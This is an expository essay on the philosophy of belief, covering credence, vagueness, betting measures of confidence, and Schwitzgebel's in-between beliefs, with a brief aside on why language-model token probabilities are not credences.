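# Degree of belief and degree of being a believer

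## Confidence in a claim and being a believer

In philosophy, a degree of belief is how confident someone is that a claim is true. Philosophers usually write it as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is certainty that the claim is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. Someone who thinks there is one chance in ten of rain tomorrow has a degree of belief of 0.1 that it will rain. The phrase could also be read as the degree to which something has beliefs at all, but the 0.1 doesn't measure that. The person who thinks rain is unlikely is as much a believer as anyone else, while a forecasting program that prints "90%" for the same day may believe nothing.

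Suppose the program works in the simplest way. It searches a record of past weather for the hundred days whose air pressure and humidity were closest to today's, finds that rain followed on ninety of them, and prints 90%. Whether such a program has beliefs depends on what having beliefs requires, which philosophers disagree about, but the percentage is irrelevant to that question. If rain had followed on only ten of those days, the program would have printed 10% and been no more or less of a believer.

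### What the words mean

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition because they mean the same thing (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief*, 2006). Belief is an attitude towards a proposition. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe it as "the attitude we have when we regard something as true". Belief in this sense doesn't imply doubt, as "I believe so" often does in conversation. It doesn't require attention either. A person believes that this is the 21st century even while she is thinking about lunch.

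To believe a proposition outright is simply to take it to be true. A person can believe that it will rain, disbelieve it (believe that it will not rain), or withhold judgement. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, and it can take any value from 0 to 1. People often have both an outright belief and a credence in the same proposition. In *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, Keefe (2026) believes outright that London is in England and that Bern is in Switzerland, and she is more confident of the first. But someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open, so some philosophers would deny that she believes it will lose. Philosophers dispute how credence and outright belief are related, and also how to measure a credence, which is traditionally done with bets.

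"Degree of belief" is an older name for credence, and several philosophers have complained about it. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, prefers "credence" because the longer phrase suggests that a credence is a kind of belief, and she wants to leave that question open. Moon (2017), in *Beliefs Do Not Come in Degrees*, accepts that confidence comes in degrees but argues that belief does not. These complaints are about how confidence relates to belief in people, who have both, and do not address which things have confidence or beliefs.

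A believer, in this report, is anything that has beliefs or credences. The definition includes credences because of a view, which Keefe examines and rejects, that believing something means being completely certain of it. People are almost never completely certain, so on this view they have almost no outright beliefs. A defender of the view could reply that people don't need outright beliefs because they have credences. Someone with credences but no outright beliefs would still have opinions about the world, so it would be odd to say she isn't a believer.

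A word is vague when it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. *Vagueness* (Varzi 2003) uses the example of "bald". Picasso clearly was bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but for some men in between the question has no determinate answer, because the way people use the word doesn't fix a cutoff number of hairs. Keefe argues that "believes" is vague in the same way as "tall", "red" and "hungry".

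### One claim, one belief, the whole subject

A credence relates a subject to a proposition. In the notation Cr(*S*, *p*) = 0.1, *S* is the subject and *p* is the proposition, and the same subject will have many other credences in other propositions. Jackson, for example, has a credence of about 0.8 that she will get to the gym later in the day and about 0.9999 that the sun will rise tomorrow. Being a believer involves only a subject. It describes the person as a whole and stays the same while her credences change with new information.

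A low credence also does not imply a low degree of being a believer. A credence of 0 in rain is complete certainty that it will stay dry, which is a very strong opinion about the weather. A stone has no credence in rain, so Cr(stone, rain) is undefined rather than 0. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads still has a definite attitude about the coin.

Someone who is clearly a believer can have a particular belief only in a borderline way, and this is easily confused with both degree of belief and degree of being a believer. Keefe borrows an example from Eric Schwitzgebel of a man who slowly forgets the surname of a college neighbour. At first he clearly believes that the neighbour had that name, and thirty years later he clearly does not. For some years in between, he can recall the name only with the right prompting, and "he believes that his neighbour was called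 so-and-so" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. He remains a believer throughout, with many other clear beliefs. His confidence need not have fallen smoothly from high to low. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls such states "in-between" and warns against treating them all as a credence of about 0.6. In his examples, a person feels quite sure of something in some situations and quite sure of its opposite in others, rather than mildly confident all the time.

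A subject as a whole may also be a borderline case of a believer. Every adult believer began as a single fertilized cell, which had no beliefs. Either there was a first instant at which the growing child had a belief, or there was a period when it was neither clearly a believer nor clearly not one. The second seems easier to accept, though people who think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find will choose the first.

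A similar gradation runs across species. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and guide them down into the mud, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief sets out, explained belief in terms of inner systems whose function is to track the world, and the magnet is such a system. But he denied that the bacteria have beliefs in the full sense, because they lack a connected set of such systems and do not learn by association. He thought that exactly how rich the set must be was a question of where to draw a verbal boundary, with no deep fact behind it. On a view like his, a creature near the boundary would be a borderline believer, and further research into it would not settle whether it has beliefs.

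Schwitzgebel remarks in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that nearly every property with a complicated physical or functional basis, such as baldness or happiness, allows borderline cases. *Borderline consciousness* defends the same claim about being conscious, which many people take to be simply present or simply absent. Neither argument is about belief, but if complicated properties generally have borderline cases, there would have to be some special reason for being a believer to lack them.

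The closest comparison for "believer" is "tall". Height is measured in centimetres, and "tall" applies to everyone above some rough height. Moon argues that being tall does not itself come in degrees, since "Billy is taller than Sandy" only compares two heights and can be true of two short boys. If "believer" works like "tall", some systems will have more of the underlying capacities than others. But calling a system "20% a believer" would require a way to measure those capacities and add them up, which the ordinary meaning of the word does not provide.

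### Not knowing, and claims that are themselves vague

A researcher who says there is a 20% chance that a system has beliefs is reporting her own credence in that proposition. She is the subject of the credence, and the system is only what the proposition is about. Her 20% doesn't mean that the system is a believer to degree 0.2, just as a 20% chance of rain doesn't mean that the rain will be light.

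The researcher's 0.2 credence that the system is a believer is compatible with its being as full a believer as she is, and also with its having no beliefs. Suppose that the degree to which a thing is a believer runs from 0 to 1, and that she thinks only 0 and 1 are possible for the system. Her expected value is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. A colleague who is certain that the system's degree is exactly 0.2 has the same expected value but a different view. If both views were reasonable and the two then learned all the facts, she would move to 0 or 1 and he would stay at 0.2. A third person might spread her confidence over all the possibilities, giving 0.2 to "clearly a believer", 0.3 to "borderline" and 0.5 to "clearly not". These numbers add up to 1 because they are all credences, and the 0.3 is how likely she thinks it is that the system is a borderline case.

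The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness contrasts two kinds of uncertainty. People who look at a boy may be unable to tell whether he is obese, and his mother can try to settle it by working out his body mass index. But no measurement can settle whether someone who cuts one head off a two-headed man has decapitated him. An observer's uncertainty about whether someone believes a claim is often like the first example, since more investigation could reduce it, while a true borderline case is like the second. Schwitzgebel says his in-between cases are of the second kind, because one could know everything about a person and still be unable to say whether she believes the claim. In practice, an observer may be unsure whether a case is borderline or whether she hasn't investigated it enough.

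A vague claim, such as "this man is tall", can also look like a case of borderline belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man who is 180 cm, for whom the question has no absolute answer. Someone who has just measured him may still hesitate to call him tall. She knows for certain that he is 180 cm and hesitates because the word "tall" is vague, so she is not a borderline believer.

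The same encyclopedia entry includes a curve that gives the probability that a man's height exceeds the cut-off for "tall", where the cut-off follows a bell curve centred at 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability is 0.5 at 180 cm and about 0.84 at 185 cm. That 0.84 could pass for an ordinary credence, but it reflects only variation in the cut-off, since the man's height is given. Someone who has glimpsed a stranger across a street might also give 0.84 to the claim that he is over 180 cm, but her uncertainty is about his height. Measuring him would resolve it, whereas measuring the first man would not resolve where the cut-off for "tall" lies.

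If Keefe is right that "believes" is vague, then "this system has beliefs" can be vague in the same way, and a borderline believer is a system for which that claim is borderline. An ordinary person who wonders whether a man of 180 cm is tall is clearly a believer herself, and the man is the borderline case. If she wonders instead whether some system has beliefs, the system may be a borderline believer, and she can be completely confident that it is one.

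### Where language models come in

Today the confusion arises most often over language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06. The 0.9 is the probability of a word in a text, but it looks like a credence, and someone who calls credences "degrees of belief" may take it as a measure of how much the model believes. Getting from the 0.9 to a degree of confidence that Canberra is the capital takes further steps. Even if we had a sound way of taking them, we would still have to ask, as with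 the rain program, whether the model is a believer, so that the confidence would be its own. A model can also output the words "I am 90% sure", and that figure need not agree with the token probabilities.

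## What a degree of belief is

Long before the twentieth century, people held that if an event has a probability of two-thirds, one ought in some sense to believe to degree two-thirds that it will happen, but nobody had a good account of what such a belief would be. In Clarke and Staffel's debate *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), Clarke traces the first adequate account to the English philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who wrote in the 1920s and 1930s. Ramsey saw that if the phrase "a belief two-thirds of certainty" meant nothing, a mathematical theory of such beliefs would mean nothing either. Both men explained these beliefs in terms of what a person who held them would choose.

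### Measuring a credence with a bet

De Finetti defined credence in terms of bets. If someone regards £600 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £900 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, so that she would as readily buy it as sell it, then her credence in rain is 600/900, or 2/3. If she buys at that price, she gains £300 if it rains and loses £600 if it doesn't, so with a credence of 2/3 her expected gain is 2/3 × £300 − 1/3 × £600 = £0. She should be glad to buy the ticket at £500 or sell it at £700.

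The method goes wrong when an extra pound matters less to someone the more she already has. Suppose she has no other money and the value of a sum to her is its square root, so that £900 is worth 30 to her and £400 is worth 20. If her credence in rain is 2/3, the ticket is worth 2/3 × 30 = 20 to her, the same as £400 in cash. The method would then put her credence at 400/900, or about 0.44, instead of 2/3.

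Ramsey's method avoids this by working out her values and her credence together, from her preferences alone. If she wants a prize but doesn't care whether she wins it if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, her credence in heads must be 1/2. We can then use tosses of the coin to measure what money is worth to her. She is indifferent between £100 for certain and a toss for £400 or nothing, so £100 is halfway in value between nothing and £400. She is also indifferent between £400 and a toss for £900 or £100, so £400 is halfway between those two. The steps in value from nothing to £100, from £100 to £400 and from £400 to £900 are therefore equal, and £400 is worth two-thirds as much to her as £900. Since she is indifferent between £400 and the rain ticket (and doesn't care about the weather for its own sake), her credence in rain is 2/3.

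Ramsey showed that this works in general if a person's preferences are orderly enough. He assumed that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. He also assumed that she treats some proposition, like the coin's landing heads, as an even chance and has no stake in it, and that for any two outcomes there is another halfway between them in value. Given these and a few more technical assumptions, her preferences determine her credences, which obey the laws of probability. Her preferences also determine how much she values each outcome, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Philosophers call this a representation theorem because the numbers represent her preferences, in that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credences in them. Few people's preferences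 are so orderly, so in practice the method gives an approximation at best.

De Finetti also has a representation theorem, which explains how people can learn from a coin without supposing that it has an objective chance of landing heads, whereas Ramsey's is used to measure credences. De Finetti thought that there were no objective probabilities, only people's credences, so he couldn't say that two people who disagree about a coin are both trying to discover its real chance of landing heads. He considered people who give the same credence to all sequences of the same length with the same number of heads, so that heads-heads-tails is as likely for them as tails-heads-heads. As they watch more tosses, their estimates will converge on the proportion of heads that they observe.

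### Feelings, inner states and choices

Ramsey rejected the view that a degree of belief is the strength of a feeling of conviction. He thought it inconvenient, because it is hard to put numbers on feelings, and also false, because the beliefs we hold most strongly often come with almost no feeling. Nobody feels strongly about what she takes for granted, so someone crossing her kitchen can be practically certain that the floor will hold her and feel nothing about it. Philosophers who use "confidence" and "credence" interchangeably, as Moon and Jackson (2020) do in *Credence*, should therefore not mean a feeling by either word. Ramsey's argument doesn't show that something incapable of any feeling could have credences, because his examples were people, who have feelings about other things.

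There are two ways to understand what Ramsey's method measures. On the mentalist reading, a credence is a real state of mind which, together with desires, causes a person's choices. Her choices are evidence of her credence in the way that a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. On the behaviourist reading, to have a credence of 2/3 in rain is just to choose, or to be disposed to choose, in the pattern described above, whatever goes on in the mind. Ramsey's 1926 essay leans towards the mentalist reading, since he called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. Three years later, his *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced that psychological reading with one on which the laws of probability are a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

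Some people seem to have credences that don't show up in their choices. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, mentions someone who refuses, on religious grounds, to bet. She may have a high credence that gamblers go to hell, though nobody could get her to bet on it. A behaviourist can answer that her credence shows up in other preferences, such as her preference for staying away from casinos. A harder case is an imaginary monk who has no preferences at all but still thinks that it will probably rain. The behaviourist has to say that the monk has no credence in rain, which is hard to accept. The mentalist can say that he has the credence but no desires that would make it affect his preferences.

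The two readings also set different conditions for having any credence at all. For the behaviourist, a system needs preferences, or at least choices that follow the right pattern. The rain program that only prints a percentage chooses nothing, so it has no credences. But suppose someone connects it to a betting account, where it buys any rain ticket priced below what its percentage implies and sells any priced above. On a day when it prints 90%, it will trade just as a person with a credence of 0.9 in rain would, and a strict behaviourist might have to grant it that credence. He could also refuse, on the ground that Ramsey's theorem requires preferences over a wide range of outcomes and the program trades only one kind of ticket. A looser behaviourism would give a system whichever credences best fit its choices, even if the fit is imperfect. In each case the decision depends on the program's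 pattern of choices, so the program would have the same claim to a credence if it printed 10% and traded accordingly.

Mentalists hold that a system must have the right kind of mental states before it can be assigned any degree of belief. On this view, a credence of 0.1 in rain is such a state, so a subject who has it meets the condition as fully as one whose credence is 0.9. The betting program may or may not meet the condition, and its trades are at most evidence that it does.

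Mentalists need not suppose that people have numbers in their heads. In *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, Schwarz points out that the scale from 0 to 1 is a convention and that a scale from 0 to 100 would work as well. He is attracted to the idea that the numbers measure comparative confidence, such as being more confident that the sun will rise than that the bus will be on time. If someone's comparisons satisfy certain formal conditions, exactly one assignment of probabilities represents them. Staffel repeats a comparison with gases, which have a temperature although no molecule carries a number. If that is right, a system could have credences without storing any probabilities. Storing them would not be enough either, since the rain program stores 0.9 and may have no attitude towards rain.

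Some philosophers, including Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, treat degree of belief as a basic notion that needs no definition in terms of bets or preferences. On this view, the monk can have credences without having preferences, but we are left without a test for which things have credences.

### Whether belief itself comes in degrees

Ramsey and de Finetti called what they were measuring a degree of belief, but philosophers disagree about whether it is one. The usual argument that it is starts from confidence. We are fairly confident that a computer will start and more confident that the sun will rise, so belief comes in degrees. Moon objects that this follows only if confidence and belief are the same thing, which people who give the argument tend to assume. He also doesn't think that believing some things "firmly" shows that belief comes in degrees. A belief's firmness could come in degrees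 even if belief does not, just as a deer's mass comes in degrees but being a deer does not.

His own argument begins with the idea that a property comes in degrees if two things could both have it and one could have more of it. A 5-gram marble and a 25-gram snow globe both have mass, and the globe has more. Each specific amount, such as 5 grams, is a way of having mass. So if belief came in degrees, there would have to be an ordered series of amounts, each a way of believing. Degrees of confidence are the obvious candidates, but slight confidence that it will rain is not a way of believing that it will rain. Someone might therefore count only the high degrees, as on the threshold view, which equates believing a proposition with having a credence in it above some level.

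Moon replies with the example of a millionaire. Someone with $1,000,010 has more money than someone with $1,000,005, but she isn't more of a millionaire. He generalises this as the Anti-Threshold Condition: if one property comes in degrees, and the degrees of a second property are only some of the degrees of the first, then the second does not come in degrees. If believing is having enough confidence, it is like being a millionaire, and only the confidence comes in degrees.

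Clarke thinks that the Anti-Threshold Condition is false. Being thirsty comes in degrees, and only the higher degrees count as being parched, yet one person can be more parched than another. "Tall" and "towering" look like another such pair. Moon supports the condition by pointing out that one short boy can be taller than another. But if the floor is wetter than the counter, then the floor is wet, so this reasoning doesn't apply to every word that allows comparison. Clarke admits that one could take "more parched" to mean only "thirstier, and both are parched", though he sees no reason why one must. Moon could adopt this reading, so these examples count against his condition but don't refute it.

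Clarke's positive case is an analogy with marriage. Some marriages are stronger than others, but in the countries we know, a couple is either married or not. He imagines a country, Freedonia, that reforms its marriage law. Traditional marriage combined many things, such as living together, sharing income and being each other's heirs, and some of these can hold to a greater or lesser extent. The new law recognises degrees of "matrimony", with corresponding rights, and traditional marriage becomes the highest degree. Clarke thinks Ramsey and de Finetti did the same with belief. Believing something involves being ready to assert it, act on it and reason from it. Credence loosens the link with action, so someone can be prepared to act on a proposition at some odds but not at others. Credence is then a broader notion that has belief as a special case, as circles are a special case of ellipses.

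The analogy between credence and marriage fits badly at the bottom of the scale. Two strangers are not married to any degree because there is no relation between them, whereas a credence of 0 is a definite opinion. Anyone who relies on the analogy may conclude that things with low credences hardly have opinions.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Moon allows decision theorists to define "degree of belief" as a technical term and says his thesis is about belief in the ordinary sense. Clarke says that credence is a technical notion and that his main point doesn't depend on how people ordinarily talk about belief. Staffel thinks the question becomes easy once we separate two mental states, treating something as true and treating it as more or less likely. If you hold four of the ten tickets in a lottery and your friend holds six, you think your friend is more likely to win, but you don't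 treat it as true that your friend will win or that you will. Treating something as true does not come in degrees, while treating it as likely does, and we can call both states belief.

The views differ in substance on how the two states are related. Staffel proposes that if we represent people's attitudes with credences, we should represent treating something as true as a credence of 1 in a particular context. Williamson challenges equating belief with credence 1 with an example. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The chance that the first *n* tosses all land heads is (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as *n* grows, so the chance of at least one tails is 1. She has a credence of 1 that tails will come up and bets accordingly, but cautiously forms no belief about whether it will. Then every toss lands heads, which had probability 0 but was possible. Indira was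 not mistaken about anything, as she would have been if she had believed that tails would come up. For Williamson, to believe something outright is to be disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do, and Indira relied only on the premise that the chance was 1.

Moon and Jackson argue that credences are themselves beliefs. To have a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads is to believe that heads is 0.5 likely. Even someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain would then have an outright belief, that rain is 0.1 likely. Schwarz objects that a person could be very confident of something, and bet on it, while judging that her evidence makes it improbable. He would rather drop the idea of ungraded belief as a separate state. Desires vary in strength, and nobody asks how they relate to ungraded desires, because there are none. He suspects that belief is the same and that only the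 word "belief" is ungraded.

All these philosophers are arguing about people who clearly have beliefs. Moon and Jackson begin by assuming that people commonly have both beliefs and credences, and then ask how the two relate. Moon's example is a man called Jay who believes that unicorns are real. If Moon is right, Jay's belief doesn't come in degrees, however confident he is. If Clarke is right, it lies on a scale with weaker attitudes below it. Neither view makes Jay more or less of a believer. Moon remarks that "Sally has more knowledge than Fred" means only that she knows more things, which doesn't show that knowledge comes in degrees. Likewise, having more beliefs than her neighbour doesn't make an adult more of a believer.

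### Firmness

A belief is firm if the person who holds it would not easily give it up. A person can hold a belief firmly without being very confident in it, and Moon gives an example. Fred reads a religious text that he considers infallible and becomes fairly confident that it will rain on 1 January 3000. He isn't certain, because he may have misinterpreted the text. Then an angel appears to him in a vision and tells him that all future evidence about the matter, for or against, will be misleading. Fred trusts the angel completely, so nothing he hears afterwards changes his confidence. By old age he has forgotten the vision but keeps the belief out of habit. His credence has been moderately high throughout, perhaps 0.8, but almost nothing could change it.

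Staffel notes that credences can also be more or less firm when no outright belief is involved. Suppose that Anna and Ben both start out thinking that every long-run proportion of heads is equally likely for a coin. Anna then tosses it 1,000 times and gets 500 heads, while Ben has never seen it tossed. Given their starting assumption, the credence that the next toss will land heads should be (heads seen + 1)/(tosses seen + 2). This is 501/1,002 for Anna and 1/2 for Ben, so both have a credence of 0.5. They then watch ten more tosses together, all of which land heads. Ben's credence rises to 11/12, or about 0.92, and Anna's to 511/1,012, or about 0.505. Anna's credence was much firmer because she had far more evidence.

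## When having a belief is a borderline matter

Anna and Ben each have a definite credence that the coin will land heads, even though Ben's would change more easily. Many attitudes are less definite. Someone may sincerely say that something is true but act, feel and reason as though it were false, which makes it hard to say whether she believes it. Schwitzgebel designed his account of belief to describe such people.

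### Matching a stereotype

A disposition is a tendency to do something, or to enter some state, under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry. A hot-tempered person is disposed to get angry at small provocations, cool off slowly after a fight and get frustrated quickly when thwarted. Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of tendencies that people associate with a trait or a belief its dispositional stereotype. He thinks that being hot-tempered is just matching the stereotype for it, and that belief works in much the same way.

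His example is Joe's belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the dispositions in the stereotype for this belief are behavioural. Joe will say that there is beer in the fridge if someone asks, look there when he wants one, and offer one to a thirsty guest. Others are cognitive dispositions to enter further mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Others are phenomenal dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised if he opens the fridge and the beer has gone. Nobody could list all the dispositions, but we don't need a full list to know what goes with a belief. If we heard that someone believed that Ed's bowling ball was full of custard, we could work out what she would be likely to do and expect, although probably nobody has ever believed it.

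On this account, believing a proposition means matching its stereotype closely enough and in the right respects. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even feeling sure of a sentence when one says it to oneself doesn't guarantee belief, since one may not understand it. Someone with all the dispositions believes the proposition, and someone with none doesn't. Between these extremes, the more of the dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the more apt it is to say that she believes it.

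How closely someone has to match a typical believer to count as having a belief depends on why we are asking. A child who is studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it, but she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. It is fair to say that she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but it may not be if we want to know what she understands about the history. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but the best short description of it is different.

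Schwitzgebel's account differs from the behaviourist reading of credence because it includes phenomenal dispositions. The behaviourist reading had trouble with the monk who has no preferences but thinks that it will probably rain. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined a similar case, a species of "weather watchers" who have beliefs and desires about the weather but cannot act on them. Schwitzgebel can count the weather watchers as believers because they have the right experiences and draw the right conclusions, and because their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour.

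A missing disposition does not count against a belief if there is an excuse for its absence. Joe may be so stingy with his beer that he never offers it to guests or even admits that he has any. Someone may have rigged a bomb to go off if he speaks. In either case, we wouldn't doubt that he believes there is beer in his fridge. But suppose he tells a thirsty guest that there is none, and he isn't lying, hasn't misunderstood the question and is under no threat. Nothing excuses this deviation from the stereotype, so we would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

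Excused deviations tend to be brief and limited. When the guest goes home or the bomb squad has finished, Joe behaves like anyone else with beer in the fridge, and until then he is probably still thinking about the beer. If he denied having beer without an excuse, we would expect him to deviate in other ways too, such as by going out to buy more. Schwitzgebel doubts that any exact rule separates excused deviations from unexcused ones, and he thinks this is normal for useful generalisations. For example, a public holiday or a freak snowstorm doesn't refute the claim that Los Angeles traffic slows down at about five o'clock on weekdays, though nobody could list all the exceptions in advance. Some cases fall in between. If Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think that Budweiser is a kind of beer, it is unclear whether he believes that there is beer in the fridge.

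### Ellen and Geraldine

Ellen is twenty and studied Spanish for four years at school. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, since she has learned many words like "mesa" (table) and "vaca" (cow). But she also correctly uses words such as "anarquista", which is masculine when the anarchist is a man. She would stop agreeing with the rule if one of these words came to mind, but usually none does. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about it, but saying so would be misleading if we want to know whether she is likely to make embarrassing mistakes when she speaks Spanish.

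Geraldine's teenage son, Adam, smokes marijuana. Over lunch she can criticise a friend whose daughter uses drugs and sincerely deny that Adam has any such problem. When he comes home at two in the morning with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that she thinks he smokes, and in others she would take it back and mean it. Even if we say that her belief changes with the situation, it is unclear which belief she has for most of the day, when she is busy with something else, such as a client's accounts.

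Schwitzgebel answers that neither woman quite believes the proposition or quite fails to, and he doesn't mean that they have a hidden belief we can't discover. If believing is just matching the stereotype, then a full description of Geraldine's dispositions includes everything that could make it true that she believes that Adam smokes marijuana. Any new evidence about her would be evidence of another disposition, which would make the description more complete but leave the pattern mixed. On this view, she has no internal record in which "Adam smokes marijuana" either is or isn't written, and the question of what she "really" believes has no answer beyond the description of her dispositions.

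A credence of about 0.6 would not describe Geraldine either. Someone with a steady credence of 0.6 that Adam smokes would pay up to 60p, both at lunch and at two in the morning, for a ticket that pays £1 if he does. Geraldine might pay 5p at lunch and 95p at two in the morning. These prices average 50p, close to 60p, but she does not at either time feel or act like someone who is only mildly confident.

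A middling credence can also produce a partial match with the stereotype. If Joe's credence that there is beer in the fridge is 0.75, he will hesitate before saying that there is, he will be less surprised if there isn't, and he may tell his guest "let me check" instead of offering him a beer. Schwitzgebel includes low confidence in a list of common patterns of deviation, along with self-deception, partial forgetting and failing to put two and two together. So how well someone matches the stereotype for a belief depends partly on her credence, but we can't infer a middling credence from a partial match, because many other things can produce one.

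### Juliet, and other theories of belief

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes a case that needn't involve forgetfulness, as Ellen's might, or self-deception, as Geraldine's might. Juliet is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues, sincerely and well, that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white student does, and this affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced of a black applicant's ability than of a white applicant's. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

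Some philosophers think that Juliet simply believes that the races are equal. Tamar Gendler calls her other reactions "aliefs", which are automatic and habitual and, unlike beliefs, do not respond to evidence. Schwitzgebel replies that habits often do respond to evidence, and that considered judgements often don't. If he starts parking in a new place, he soon walks towards it without thinking, whereas many liberals would be slow to give up their view of race even if they were given good evidence against it. David Hunter thinks instead that Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent and is alienated from this belief. Schwitzgebel finds this view more tempting because it captures how she treats people, but it leaves out what she concludes whenever she thinks it through.

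He compares the case to a computer that is stable except when it has recently run a print job. If his son wants to play games on a plane, he can say that it is stable. If a friend wants to print her dissertation on it, he should say that it isn't. If someone wants an accurate description, he should explain when it crashes. Likewise, a black student deciding whether to take Juliet's class could reasonably hear that she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people, while someone choosing speakers for a debate could hear that she believes in equality.

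Schwitzgebel argues that one need not think beliefs are clusters of dispositions to accept in-between cases, because the other leading theories leave room for them too. For functionalists, a belief is a state with a certain causal role. Seeing or hearing that something is so typically brings the state about, and the state typically leads the person to say so, act accordingly and draw conclusions. A state can play only part of this role. For representationalists, to believe something is to have an internal representation of it, perhaps a sentence in a language of thought, which the mind uses in the ways characteristic of belief. The mind can use a representation in some of these ways and not others, although representationalists often talk of a "belief box", which suggests that a representation is either in or out. For interpretationists, to believe something is to behave in a pattern that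 we can usefully describe by saying that one believes it, and behaviour can fit such a pattern more or less well.

Schwitzgebel has since become more critical of representationalism. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he argues that it has difficulty modelling in-between cases and beliefs that change gradually, which he calls the "Problem of Indiscrete Belief". This is compatible with his earlier point, since a theory can leave room for such cases without explaining them well.

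### Rowbottom's objection

In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) argues that credences can account for Schwitzgebel's cases. He doesn't object to in-between beliefs in principle, but he thinks the cases don't establish them. He discusses three of them, from an earlier paper, and adds that his criticism applies equally to those of Ellen and Geraldine.

The man who slowly forgets his college neighbour's name may have the memory all along, and his belief may end at the moment he can no longer access it. Even when the two lived across the hall, he couldn't have recalled the name in some possible situations, such as being blind drunk. If being unable to recall something in some situations were enough for in-between belief, no belief would ever be full. In the second case, Roshini, a teacher, always lists the small prime numbers correctly but sometimes gives her class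 a definition that would include 1. Rowbottom says that her beliefs are simply inconsistent, as those of brilliant people sometimes are. In the third, Antonio feels certain in church that God exists and feels certain elsewhere that He doesn't. Rowbottom replies with Ramsey's point that the strength of a feeling is a poor guide to a degree of belief.

Rowbottom's main proposal is that a person's credence in a proposition depends on her background information, which differs between situations. She can consistently have a credence of 1 that a shop is open given that it is Monday, and 0 given that it is Sunday. A person can therefore confidently assert something in one situation and confidently deny it in another while having ordinary credences in both. If Antonio's credence varies with his mood and not with his information, it is unstable, and perhaps irrational, but it is still a credence.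 Rowbottom suggests that we could describe in-between belief as a credence that is very sensitive to changes in context.

He also argues that mixed dispositions can hide a definite belief. Schwitzgebel took from Gilbert Ryle a description of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin, and Rowbottom picks out nine dispositions in it. A man might have only five of them, or about 56%. He tells himself that the ice is thin, draws conclusions from it, skates warily, shudders and imagines disasters, but he doesn't tell others, agree with people who say the ice is thin, object to people who deny it or warn other skaters. A good explanation is that he is a nasty prankster who is sure that the ice is thin and would love to see someone fall through it. Rowbottom asks whether this further truth about him isn't just a credence, together with some way of updating it. He adds that a stereotype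 may have no fixed number of dispositions, in which case it is hard to see what a "proportion" of them could be.

Schwitzgebel has a good answer about the prankster. The man's malice excuses the four missing dispositions, so they don't count against his belief, and Rowbottom allows that the earlier discussion of excuses deals with this problem. The case also doesn't require a fact beneath the dispositions, because the prankster would warn people if he liked them, and this too is a disposition. The example does show that we can't measure belief by counting dispositions, since 56% is neither his credence, which is close to 1, nor the degree to which he has the belief. Schwitzgebel offers no better measure. He thinks a single number is often inadequate, partly because the cases between full belief and none vary along many dimensions.

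Schwitzgebel objects that the "shifting view", his name for the idea that credences shift with context, can't describe a person's overall attitude. When Juliet is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race, it would be wrong to say that she has no belief about it, since people don't lose their beliefs when they fall asleep or think of something else. But the shifting view doesn't tell us which belief she has. He also thinks that she can react in both ways at once. While grading a black student's essay on the equality of the races, she might agree with its conclusion but undervalue the essay.

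Rowbottom could answer that Juliet's credence while she is mowing is whatever her bets would reveal if she were offered some at that moment. But a bet on whether all races are equally intelligent would make her think about the question, and she would answer as she does in debates. A bet on how well a particular black applicant will do in a test might point the other way. The result would depend on which bet we chose, and the fact that she is mowing gives us no reason to choose one over the other. He has a better answer to the case of the essay, because it involves two propositions. Juliet may have a high credence that the races are equally intelligent and a low credence that this essay is good, and the two may fit together badly, as Roshini's beliefs do. But then we can no longer tell from her credence in equality how she will judge people.

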